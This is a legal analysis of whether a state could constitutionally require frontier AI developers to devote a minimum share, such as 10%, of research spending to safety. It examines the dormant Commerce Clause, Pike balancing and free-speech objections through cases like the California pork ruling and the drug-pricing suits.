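It is less clear whether a state may directly regulate conduct outside its borders. *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) concerned an Illinois law that let the state block company takeovers, including purchases of shares from people who lived elsewhere. Four justices objected that the law directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois, by people with no connection to the state. They were one vote short of a majority, so their reasoning does not bind other courts.

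Gorsuch neither adopted nor rejected the four justices' view. He wrote in a footnote that California's rule was different because it covered only pork that companies chose to sell there. He also noted that some scholars think *Edgar* was really about the territorial limits on state power, which may follow from the structure of the Constitution.

So a developer that lost under the dormant Commerce Clause could try a structural argument. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested other grounds for a challenge in a separate opinion, including the clause that requires states to respect one another's laws and judgments, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant*.

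### Three ways to write the floor

The pork rule applied to goods sold in California, whereas a minimum share for safety research would govern how a whole company divides its work. Whether a state may set such a minimum therefore depends heavily on the company's connection to that state.

SB 53 does not limit itself to models developed or deployed in California, as the moderator of the a16z panel pointed out. The hypothetical amendment that would add the example floor has the same gap, because it counts everything a developer and its affiliates spend on AI research anywhere. Courts sometimes read a general law as covering only conduct connected with the state, to avoid a constitutional problem. A legislature would be wiser to choose the connection itself. It could write the floor in at least three ways:

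- An in-state rule would take only the AI research that a developer does in the state and require it to spend a sum equal to 10% of that research's cost on safety.
- A sales rule would bar a developer from selling access to a frontier model in the state unless it had devoted 10% of its company-wide research spending to safety in the previous year.
- An access rule would impose the company-wide 10% on any developer whose frontier model residents could use, even if the developer did not offer it to them.

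### Research done in the state

The in-state rule is the safest, and even lawyers writing for the industry accept most of the reasoning behind it. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commissioned by the American Innovators Network, a technology advocacy group, says that states are "on relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within their borders.

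The rule's weakness is that it would require much less safety research. If the hypothetical developer spent $4 billion of its $10 billion research budget in California, it would have to devote $400 million to safety. It already spends $300 million on safety across the whole company, so it would need to add only $100 million instead of $700 million.

California could demand more by counting only safety research done within the state. But then the developer could comply by moving safety researchers from Seattle to San Francisco, and a court might suspect that California was trying to attract jobs.

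Spending on computing power is harder to assign to a state than salaries are, because a researcher in San Francisco may start a training run on chips in Texas. If California counted that run as Californian research, the spending minimum would apply to more money, but the developer could object that California was regulating work done in Texas.

A developer could also reduce its duty by moving capability researchers to Nevada. That possibility would not make the rule unconstitutional, since Gorsuch treated such moves as an ordinary result of state laws, but it would give California a reason to prefer a sales rule, which a company could not escape by relocating.

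### Sales in the state

The sales rule most resembles the pork rule. A developer could break it only by selling in the state, however it organised its research elsewhere. Allon Kedem, another of the a16z panellists, thought the pork producers' argument had failed because the sale that broke the law took place in California. Kedem had represented the drug industry's trade association in a brief supporting the producers, so he had no obvious reason to overstate California's case.

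But the sales rule would depend on the seller's entire research budget, including projects that have nothing to do with the model on sale. Proposition 12 concerned the meat itself, and whether a particular pig had had room to turn around. The difference matters because a state may ban shirts that children sewed, but it is less clear that it may ban every shirt from a company that employs children in an unrelated factory.

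Farmers could also raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest as before. A developer cannot have a safety share of 10% for California and 3% for Texas, because it has only one research budget. It would have to comply everywhere or stop selling in California.

California's best answer is the *Exxon* case. Maryland objected to Exxon's business structure, not its petrol, and made the company choose between running stations in Maryland and producing oil, which it did only in other states. The Supreme Court allowed this, so a state can sometimes set conditions on a seller as well as on its product. But the Court mainly considered discrimination and burdens on commerce, so the case does not settle whether a state may use conditions on sales to govern a company's research elsewhere.

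Some judges would be reluctant to go that far. Justice Kavanaugh warned in the pork case that another state might bar goods from producers that did not pay for their employees' birth control. With such a law, as with a research floor, a state would use access to its market to change how a company behaves everywhere.

California could reduce the difficulty by applying the floor to each model separately. It could ban the sale of a model unless at least 10% of the research spending behind that model had gone to safety. The safety share would then be a fact about the product, just as a pig's living conditions are a fact about the pork. But research into how models reach their answers often serves several models at once, so a developer would have to divide the cost among them. It could assign most of its safety spending to the models it sold in California.

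Even the company-wide version would probably pass the extraterritoriality test, because it regulates sales in the state and the Supreme Court has refused to strike down such laws merely for their effects elsewhere. The fact that the developer cannot separate its markets would matter more under Pike balancing.

### Any model that residents can reach

Mezzina illustrated the danger of an access rule with a variation on the pork case, in which California made it illegal to raise pigs inhumanely if their meat later reached the state. An Iowa farmer who raised pigs this way would break California's law while in Iowa, perhaps without knowing where the meat would go. Mezzina thought such a law would raise serious constitutional questions.

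An access rule could catch an AI developer in the same way. Suppose a large developer in California published a model's weights for anyone to download, and a start-up in Chicago used them to serve customers in Illinois. Under an Illinois access rule, the developer would owe a 10% safety share even if it had never done business in the state, and it could not take the weights back.

In 2025, a federal appeals court blocked a drug-pricing law with a similar structure. The Minnesota law penalised makers of generic drugs for excessive price increases on drugs that reached the state's consumers. The makers sold to national wholesalers, and neither the makers nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. The state conceded that a manufacturer in Colorado could face a penalty for the price it charged a distributor in New Jersey if the drugs ended up in Minnesota.

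In *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General*, Judge Jonathan Kobes (2025) wrote for the Eighth Circuit that Minnesota was controlling the price of sales wholly outside the state. The drug makers therefore did not need to prove discrimination. Minnesota's law also made it harder for companies to leave the state's market than California's pork rule did. According to the Association for Accessible Medicines' *Brief of Appellee* (2024), a manufacturer that withdrew from Minnesota to avoid the law faced a $500,000 penalty.

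A research floor does not control prices, so the main holding would not apply to it. But Kobes also compared Minnesota's law with the one in *Edgar*, because both directly regulated transactions in other states, and that reasoning could extend to research. Minnesota's law failed even though the drug makers held Minnesota licences, so a developer's registration to do business in Illinois might not justify an access rule there.

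The decision is a limited precedent. The judges were deciding whether to block the law during the lawsuit, so they ruled only that the drug makers were likely to win. The parties then agreed to a final judgment, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota entered in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). The Eighth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois.

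Other courts disagree about these laws. The Congressional Research Service (2026) contrasts a 2018 appeals court decision against a Maryland drug-pricing law with a federal trial court's refusal to block a similar law in Illinois. In the Illinois case, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2025), Chief Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois wrote that the Eighth Circuit had misread the pork case, since the older price laws were struck down for being protectionist. In her view, the Supreme Court's recent cases leave only the discrimination test and Pike balancing.

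Kendall still saw "some force" in the drug makers' position, because Illinois had reversed the structure of California's pork rule. The pork rule regulated sales in California because of what had happened earlier elsewhere, whereas Illinois regulated sales elsewhere because of what happened later in Illinois. An access rule would follow the Illinois pattern.

A state could defend an access rule by citing the scale of the danger. A model that helped someone release a pathogen could kill people in Illinois no matter where its developer worked. Arnold & Porter accept that serious effects within a state may justify regulating conduct outside it, but they doubt that North Dakota could regulate AI development everywhere merely because it wants AI to be safe. All fifty states could also make the argument from catastrophic risk equally well, so a court that accepted it would have trouble finding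 a limit. A low safety share also does not itself injure anyone in Illinois, even if it makes an injury more likely.

The access rule is easier to defend when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can often locate users and block those in a particular state. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether such blocking is feasible, and they think the pork case supports this view.

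Older internet cases support the same conclusion. Mezzina recalled that courts once stopped Vermont from regulating web pages that anyone in the world could read. As technology for locating users improved, judges became more willing to accept state rules, as in a dispute over whether California could require captions on CNN's online videos. CNN could provide captions to Californians without changing what viewers in other states saw. A developer could similarly block Californians, but it could not give them a model with a separate research budget.

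A state could therefore strengthen an access rule by exempting developers that took reasonable steps to keep its residents from using their models. The rule would then work much like a sales rule. The exemption would do little to help developers of models that anyone can download.

### Why California is on firmer ground

Several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have their headquarters in California, so an in-state rule there could affect a large amount of research without regulating anyone in another state. The same rule in New York or Illinois would be just as lawful but would cover only the research done there. Those states would need a sales or access rule to change the budgets of most leading developers.

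California could also try to apply the floor to the entire research budget of any developer headquartered in the state, including the work of teams elsewhere. Such a developer clearly has a connection to California, unlike the people in *Edgar*. But the federal appeals court that covers California has ruled that such a connection is not always enough.

That case concerned a California law that gave artists 5% of the price when someone resold their work. Sellers had to pay if they lived in California or the sale took place there, as Judge Susan Graber (2015) explained in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc*, although Arnold & Porter describe the law as covering art by Californians.

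The Ninth Circuit held that California could not demand the royalty when a resident sold a painting in another state, but it left the royalty in place for sales in California. According to JD Supra, the judges wrote that a state may not regulate commerce wholly outside its borders, "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State". Applied literally, that principle would also invalidate an access rule based on the danger to residents.

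The pork case weakened *Sam Francis* but did not overrule it. The Ninth Circuit had relied on a broad statement in *Healy* that the Supreme Court has now read more narrowly. Because eleven Ninth Circuit judges decided *Sam Francis* together, federal judges in California must follow it unless it clearly conflicts with a later Supreme Court ruling.

California could argue that a research budget differs from the sale of a painting because executives in San Francisco decide how to divide the budget, so the state would be regulating a decision made in California. The developer could reply that a seller in Los Angeles who sells a painting in New York also makes that decision in California. A court could reasonably accept either argument, so covering research done in other states would be a real legal risk for California.

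Illinois faces a more awkward precedent. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Illinois, struck down Indiana's rules on how out-of-state makers of e-cigarette liquid ran their production, including the security of their premises. Such rules are closer to a research floor than limits on drug prices are. Indiana had imposed them as a condition of selling there, so the case could be used against a sales rule as well as an access rule. The Illinois district court thought that the pork case had undermined *Legato Vapors*, but only the Seventh Circuit or the Supreme Court can overrule it.

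New York is outside both of these circuits, but it would probably borrow the RAISE Act's scope, which extends to models operating in New York. A floor with that scope could apply to a California company merely because someone else was running its model in New York. The state would do better to limit the floor to developers that sell there.

### How far apart are industry and its critics?

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argues in its introduction to the a16z panel for a division of labour. Congress would write the rules for AI as a nationwide market, while each state would act against people who use AI to cause harm there. On that view, even California should not require laboratories in San Francisco to spend a minimum share on safety research.

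The Supreme Court has not adopted the firm's division. States set factory safety rules and pollution limits for companies within their borders, even when those companies produce goods for the whole country. The division makes more sense as advice to Congress, which could adopt it by statute, than as an account of what the Constitution already forbids.

The lawyers on the panel were more cautious than their host. They agreed that out-of-state effects alone would not invalidate a law, and mostly criticized states that regulate conduct elsewhere. William Jay was particularly worried by laws that would stop a developer from deploying a model anywhere until it had filed documents with one state. His objection would also apply to a spending floor enforced by a nationwide ban on releasing models. California should therefore limit any ban to sales within the state.

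Scholars and advocates who favour state authority think such lawsuits have become harder to win. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Big Business Loses Dormant Commerce Clause as Tool Against States* says that challenges to neutral state laws were already unlikely to succeed before the pork case. But the article is mainly about Pike balancing, and its argument supports a sales rule more than an access rule. Bradley Joondeph, a law professor whom the Illinois district court cites, thinks the Supreme Court "glided past" the question of what the ban on extraterritorial laws covers.

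The next important answer may come from the drug makers' appeal in Illinois. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the Seventh Circuit to hold that a state may not directly regulate out-of-state deals between parties with no connection to the state. Illinois filed its own brief in July 2026, and no decision is known. If the state wins, the ruling could weaken *Legato Vapors* and make it easier for Illinois to defend a research floor. If the drug makers win on the Chamber's theory, an access rule would be very hard to defend in Illinois, but California could still regulate the laboratories within its borders.

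## Would a floor burden interstate commerce too heavily?

A single state's research floor would probably survive Pike balancing, the test for state laws that treat local and out-of-state companies alike. Developers would have a better case if several states set floors and each counted different work as safety research, because a developer would then have to spend separately to meet each floor.

### How Pike balancing works

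The test is named after a dispute over Arizona cantaloupes, in which the grower would have had to spend $200,000 on a packing plant to obey the state.

A court now applies the test in four steps:

1. It checks that the law treats local and outside businesses alike. If not, the much stricter discrimination test applies.
2. It asks whether the law serves a legitimate local interest.
3. It asks whether the challenger has shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. If not, the challenger loses.
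4. It compares the burden with the "putative", or claimed, local benefits. It tolerates more burden for a more important interest, and considers whether the state could have served that interest as well with less effect on other states.

According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, an even-handed law survives unless its burden is "clearly excessive" relative to its benefits. A judge who thinks the burden and benefits are about equal must therefore uphold the law.

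The example floor easily passes the first two steps, because every large developer must meet the same 10% minimum and preventing mass deaths is a legitimate aim. The dispute would be over how much the floor burdens interstate commerce and how much it benefits California.

### How the justices divided over pork

The closest guide is the 2023 pork case. The lower courts had dismissed the producers' claim without hearing evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal five to four, but the five justices in the majority gave different reasons. The table summarises the opinions that Barnett and Blackman (2023) reprint in *Constitutional Law*.

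| Justices | Could a court weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to the lower court |

Three justices would have stopped courts from weighing the burdens of laws like this one against their benefits, because they thought judges had no neutral way to compare farmers' costs with voters' moral objections to cruelty. Some scholars had already proposed giving up this balancing for all genuinely even-handed laws. Denning (2008) argued in *Dormant Commerce Clause Doctrine* that the Constitution's framers wanted to prevent trade quarrels that might break up the union, not to guarantee free trade.

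But six justices kept the test, and five thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. Barrett was one of the five, but the producers lost because she did not think a court could weigh that burden against the law's benefits.

If the justices kept to these positions, a developer could win with the votes of Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson and one other justice. Barrett might be the easiest to persuade. She objected to weighing money against a moral judgement, but a research floor is meant to prevent deaths and property damage, and courts assign a dollar value to both when they award compensation. California's safety rationale could therefore make her more willing to weigh the law's benefits against its burden on commerce. She might still refuse, because nobody knows how much a given amount of research spending lowers the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

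The developer could not count on the other four justices either. They voted only to let the lower court consider the claim further, and none of them concluded that the pork law's burden was clearly excessive.

### Has the count changed since 2023?

The same nine justices still sit on the Court. President Trump had not appointed a justice in his second term by November 4, 2026 (Stanton, *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity*, 2026), and Alito confirmed in August that he would stay for another term (ABC News, *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court*, 2026). From January, a Democratic Senate could block any replacement Trump nominated.

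No later Supreme Court ruling is known to have changed the test. In February 2026, the Court declined to hear a case about whether Maryland's cannabis licensing unlawfully favoured state residents (Mondaq's *Can States Favor Local Cannabis Businesses?*). In a newer petition in *Peridot Tree WA, Inc. v. Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Control Board*, Jensen, Chemerinsky and DeVeaux (2026) ask whether the ban on discrimination covers cannabis licensing. Both cases concern favouritism, which the example floor avoids.

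### A cost to companies or an obstacle to trade?

A developer would first point to the $700 million a year that the floor would make it move into safety research. The pork producers had predicted capital costs of $290 million to $348 million for farmers who wanted to sell in California. Chief Justice Roberts considered those costs and their wider effects quite different from the $200,000 packing plant in *Pike*. A single AI developer would have to redirect twice the higher of those estimates every year.

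A reporting duty costs far less. If ten employees costing $300,000 each prepared the yearly account of safety spending, the total would be $3 million, less than half of 1% of the $700 million. So even if a court accepted SB 53's reporting duties as a minor burden, California could not assume it would accept a floor.

But a high cost to companies does not by itself burden interstate commerce. In *Exxon*, the oil company complained that Maryland's ban on producer-owned petrol stations would force some companies to leave the state or pay more to stay. The ban also threatened to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court still upheld the ban, because the dormant Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular companies or their "methods of operation".

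Four justices applied the same reasoning to pork. If some producers refused to change their farms, others could take over their sales in California, and pork would still enter the state. A research floor could have a similar effect. A developer that spent 3% on safety might lose California customers to one that spent 10%, but no one would stop a model from entering the state.

The developer would do better to argue that the floor harms the whole market. If every large developer cut capability research by about 7%, customers across the country might wait longer for better models. If developers added new money for safety instead, the hypothetical company's research budget would rise by about 7.8%. That is not far below the 9.2% increase in farm costs that the pork producers alleged, and five justices thought the producers' allegations showed a heavy enough burden.

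However, one part of the producers' complaint does not apply well to AI. Roberts emphasised that the pork market was so interconnected that farmers would have to comply even if they did not want to sell in California. A floor that covered only companies selling AI models in the state would not apply to a developer that chose not to sell there.

The developer could reply that California is too big a market to leave. Justice Kavanaugh made this point about pork, since Californians bought 13% of the country's pork. Gorsuch answered that if market size made a law unconstitutional, voters in small states would have more power to regulate sales than voters in large ones. Only Thomas and Barrett joined that part of his opinion.

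A recent Oregon ruling gives a better idea of what a developer would have to prove at trial. The state makes packaging producers pay fees towards its recycling system, and a wholesalers' association challenged the law. Its witnesses testified that their distribution networks did not divide neatly at state borders, so Oregon's fees affected prices and packaging elsewhere. In August 2026, after a five-day trial, Judge Michael Simon rejected the claim, according to the National Law Review's *Analysis of Oregon EPR Litigation*. He accepted that individual businesses might pay more, reroute goods or raise prices, but found no substantial burden on the interstate market.

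The parallel is close because Oregon also forced national companies to spend money for a public purpose, and they could not easily confine the effects to one state. The ruling does not bind other courts, but a California judge would probably take it seriously because the two states are in the same federal circuit.

Challengers have had more success when they allege local favouritism. In April 2026, a federal court in Louisiana let waste companies proceed with a suit against Shreveport, which had directed all its rubbish to one privately managed local landfill. Beveridge & Diamond, which represented the companies, describes the ruling in *Dormant Commerce Claim Challenging Solid Waste Flow Control Proceeds To Discovery* (2026).

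xAI tried a Pike claim against Colorado's AI law. It argued that it might have to retrain its models for the whole country and that this burden was clearly excessive compared with "speculative" local benefits, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law before a judge could rule, so the argument remains untested.

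### What would several floors add up to?

Suppose California required 10% and New York 15%, and both applied their floors to the hypothetical developer's entire $10 billion research budget. The total would depend on how far the two definitions of safety research overlapped:

| Overlap between the definitions | Safety research owed | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | $1.5 billion | 15% |
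| $500 million of work counts in both states | $2 billion | 20% |
| None | $2.5 billion | 25% |

If California and New York defined safety research identically, a developer that met New York's higher floor would also meet California's. It would have to fund two separate programmes if the definitions did not overlap. For example, California might count only research on catastrophic risk, while New York counted only research on bias and everyday harms.

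If ten states each required developers to spend 10% of their budget on a different kind of research, nothing would be left for capability research. That is unlikely, since New York and Illinois copied most of their frontier laws from California's. A state that adopted the same definition of qualifying research would add little to the burden, and it could also count any spending that satisfied another state's floor.

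Floors would not add up in this way if each applied only to research done in its own state. A developer with $4 billion of research in California and $2 billion in New York would owe $400 million and $300 million, even if the two states' definitions of safety research had nothing in common. The total would be 7% of its $10 billion budget.

### How strong is the patchwork argument?

Industry groups often argue that fifty sets of AI rules would be unworkable. A line of Supreme Court cases about inconsistent state rules gives this argument some support. *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, connects those cases with current complaints about AI laws.

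In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), the Court struck down Arizona's limit on the length of trains. The limit forced railways to break up their trains at the state's border or run shorter ones through other states too. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks, while Arkansas required straight ones. A truck driver could not obey both states without changing equipment on the way, so the Court struck down Illinois's rule.

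A developer could satisfy two states' research floors by spending more, so the floors would not conflict like the mudguard rules. They would be more like the train limits, because the strictest state would determine what the company did everywhere. But California's pork law had much the same effect, and it survived. Gorsuch wrote that "Pigs are not trucks or trains" to distinguish the transport cases.

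A developer could argue that AI is more like trains than pigs because it reaches customers over a national network. The *Yale Journal on Regulation* article suggests that the cases on inconsistent rules would naturally apply to internet regulation. Roberts and the three justices who joined him also denied that Pike balancing applies only to discrimination and transport. Still, a research floor does not regulate the network, and developers could offer the same model in every state.

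The possibility of many states adopting floors would not be enough to show an excessive burden either. Exxon warned the Court that other states were considering laws like Maryland's, which together would disrupt its national business. The Court replied that Exxon's real fear was that states would all adopt the same rule, not that they would adopt different ones. That reasoning would defeat a complaint about fifty identical floors, but it would be less convincing if the floors had incompatible definitions, because the differences themselves would add to the total burden.

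In *CTS v. Dynamics* (1987), the Court upheld an Indiana law regulating voting rights in takeovers of companies incorporated there, partly because the law avoided such conflicts by leaving each company subject to only one state's voting rules. A state that limited its floor to local research could make a similar argument, since each research project would usually count in only one state.

Supporters of a single national rule also cite a November 2025 estimate from Schruers's trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI. The total depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and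 productivity.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not measure the burden at issue in a Pike case. It covers the combined effect of state AI laws on the federal budget, not the effect of one floor on trade between states. The floor would leave businesses free to adopt AI as fast as they liked, and could slow adoption only indirectly, if developers released weaker models or charged more for them. Because the estimate concerns savings, it also does not show what Californians would gain from more safety research.

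According to the same analysis, only 131 of the 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 became law, or about one in nine. Most states have no law for frontier developers. A developer that challenged a floor would need evidence of how that floor, together with any others in force, affected the market.

### May California count protection for people elsewhere?

Most of the people a safer model protects live outside California, which weakens the state's case on benefits. California has about 12% of the country's population. If a disaster would harm Americans evenly and a court counted only the harm to Californians, the floor would have to prevent about $5.8 billion of expected harm a year nationwide to match one developer's $700 million. Illinois, with less than 4% of the population, would need more than $17 billion.

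A court might well count only the benefits to the state's own residents. In *Edgar*, a case about company takeovers, the Supreme Court applied Pike balancing and gave no weight to Illinois's interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere. Chief Justice Roberts cited the case in 2023 as proof that an even-handed law can fail the test even if it has nothing to do with transport. *Edgar* is probably the best precedent for a developer, especially if a state tried to regulate research done by companies that did no business there.

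The pork case is more favourable to the state. The producers argued that California had little interest in the welfare of pigs in other states, but they conceded that a state may sometimes ban the sale of goods it considers immoral, such as those made with child labour. Californians could likewise decide not to buy AI from companies that neglect safety, regardless of who would be harmed. That would also make the floor a moral judgement, which Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett would refuse to weigh.

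California can claim some local benefit without that argument. A pathogen or cyberattack could harm millions of its residents, and the state may protect them even if people in Nevada benefit too. The state's difficulty is that the floor's costs may be out of proportion to that benefit. If a court counted costs nationwide but benefits only in California, a company-wide floor would look much worse than one limited to local research.

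The evidence that mandated spending reduces risk is suggestive but not strong. In Gan's model, the fall in risk depends on assumptions and on taking compute from customers rather than from research. Bengio and colleagues' call for one-third is evidence that prominent researchers want more spending, but it doesn't establish what an additional $700 million would achieve.

Uncertainty does not necessarily defeat the state's case, because Pike balancing considers the benefits a state claims. The pork producers conceded that states may often act on "imperfectly understood" health risks from goods sold within their borders. California could plausibly argue that it may also act on imperfectly understood risks from frontier models.

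A developer would probably respond that the public would gain nothing, because companies could meet the floor by relabelling capability research as safety research. But relabelling costs very little, so a developer that expected to comply that way could not also claim that the floor would cost it $700 million a year. It would have to show that it would honestly pay for research that did little good, or that its competitors would cheat while it did not.

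The developer could also argue that a disclosure rule or a tax credit would protect Californians while interfering much less with out-of-state research. California could answer that a disclosure rule would not fund any research and that taxpayers would bear the cost of a credit. Its answer would be stronger if it had already required developers to publish the share they spend on safety and found that publicity did not raise it.

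### Should national AI policy count against the state?

Developers could also ask a court to consider the administration's policy of keeping AI rules light so that American companies stay ahead of China. The *Yale Journal on Regulation* article reports that a draft of the 2025 executive order included the complaint that the strictest states would in effect dictate national policy. That complaint would apply more strongly to a floor that cut capability research across the industry than to most state laws.

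But Pike balancing is about burdens on commerce, and competition with China is a wider concern. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett refused to let judges reconsider a state law in light of every interest that people elsewhere might have. The four partial dissenters were willing to count economic harms that are hard to quantify, so they might consider slower innovation, but they did not suggest that courts should enforce a president's industrial policy.

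The more basic reply is that Congress can legislate if it wants a national rule. Gorsuch told the pork producers to take their case there, because Congress is better able than judges to compare economic and political interests across the country. He suspected they had sued because they had repeatedly failed to persuade Congress. A judge could say the same to AI companies, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The counter-argument is that Congress is slow and that a developer would have to pay for overlapping floors in the meantime.

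Support from the federal government might not make much difference. In 2022, a Justice Department lawyer argued in the Supreme Court on the pork producers' side, and they still lost. The *Yale Journal on Regulation* article argues that courts should often refuse to hear such challenges when the department brings them, because they would give the president power over commerce that belongs to Congress. But private companies usually bring these challenges, and a developer facing a bill of $700 million a year would have a clear right to sue.

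### How likely is a challenge to succeed?

A Pike challenge to a California floor would probably fail. Kavanaugh disagreed with the four justices who found no substantial burden, but he regarded their opinion as the controlling precedent. A federal judge in California who followed their reasoning could dismiss a developer's claim without a trial.

Dismissal is far from certain, however, because the developer could allege a more direct burden than the pork producers did. Unlike a pig farmer, it could not meet California's standard for only part of its business. Kavanaugh also wrote that better-pleaded claims against similar laws might succeed, or at least get past the first stage. California should therefore be ready to explain at trial why it chose 10% rather than 5%, and what it expects the extra research to achieve.

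## Do free speech, due process and property rights limit a floor?

Free speech, due process and property rights would probably not stop a state from requiring developers to spend 10% of their research budgets on safety, but they limit what the state can make developers say about it. Developers' strongest objection would be that a duty to publish research results or assess their own risks violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. Their next strongest would be that the word "safety" is too vague, followed by the claim that the spending duty itself restricts speech. They would have weaker arguments that a floor takes their property or unfairly singles them out. If a state collected the money and gave it to outside researchers, developers could also object to funding other people's speech.

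### Is dividing a research budget speech or conduct?

California would argue that the example floor is ordinary economic regulation. It controls how a developer divides its money, but the developer can still choose its safety projects, reach its own conclusions and say what it likes about them. If a court agreed, California would need only a rational reason for the rule. The Supreme Court has upheld minimum wages and most other economic laws on that basis since 1937.

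The state's best precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had required universities that took federal money to give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. Law schools objected because they opposed the military's policy on gay service members. The Court held that the law regulated what the schools did, and that any speech involved, such as emails announcing a recruiter's visit, was incidental.

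A developer would answer that its research produces expression. A federal appeals court held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that computer code is speech, though it let the government restrict what the code did when someone ran it. Whether a model's output is speech is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), at an early stage of the case, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

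The developer could also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Training a model arguably involves similar choices about what it will say. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the protection might be weaker where an AI tool, rather than a person, made the choices. *Moody* also clarified the test for challenging a whole statute, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) noted in a dispute over another California internet law. A developer would have to show that the floor's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones, which would be hard when most of the money goes to chips and salaries.

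*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) gives the developer a broader argument. Vermont had restricted the sale of records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed and barred drug companies from using them for marketing. The Supreme Court struck down the law and wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. Research also creates information, so a developer could argue that the floor would make it do more of the research California prefers and less of other research.

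Vermont, however, had stopped particular companies from using information to persuade doctors, and its legislature had openly wanted to weaken their message. The example floor would not stop anyone from speaking. The Supreme Court also said in *Sorrell* that rules aimed at commerce or conduct may place incidental burdens on speech, so a court would probably treat the duty to spend as conduct.

Finally, the developer would argue that the floor sorts research by subject. California recently lost a similar case over a law that protected workers who skipped their employer's meetings on politics or religion. The state said the law regulated conduct, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed because the law applied only when an employer communicated its opinion on those subjects, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California's "Captive Audience" Meeting Ban on Hold*. A research floor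 applies regardless of what a developer communicates. The state does have to determine what a project is for, but tax officials do the same when a company claims a research credit.

If a court still found a real effect on expression, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. California would have to show that the floor served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary. Preventing mass deaths easily qualifies, but the state would also need evidence that the floor would help prevent them, and that evidence is still weak.

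### When "safety" means approved opinions

A state could weaken its case by how it defines safety research. If the 10% included work to make chatbots politically balanced or less "hateful", a developer could argue that the state was using the requirement to promote its own values in the models' answers. Courts are especially hostile to laws that favour one viewpoint.

The hypothetical amendment to SB 53 avoids most of this problem by counting only research on catastrophic risk. Some of that research would teach models to refuse questions about making pathogens, but the state would be counting it because the instructions are dangerous, regardless of any opinion a model expressed. Including bias research, as Bengio and colleagues did in their proposed one-third share, would make the floor harder to defend. The legislature's stated reasons matter too, since the Supreme Court used Vermont's findings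 about drug marketing against the state in *Sorrell*.

### How courts judge compelled disclosures

A law that makes a company publish something regulates speech more directly than one that makes it spend money. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.
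- Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case, covers commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review is the most lenient. It allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so. Judges have since disagreed about whether the lenient test the Court applied extends beyond misleading advertisements.

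*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the test harder to satisfy. California had required some crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Ninth Circuit judges have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes and blocked cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller.

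In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that California could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but this law made them address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" in terms the state had chosen. By the same logic, a state could more easily defend requiring AI developers to report the share they spend on safety research than requiring them to explain whether frontier AI is dangerous.

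### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The leading case on AI disclosures is *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop any generative AI system available to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, but covers models released since 2022.

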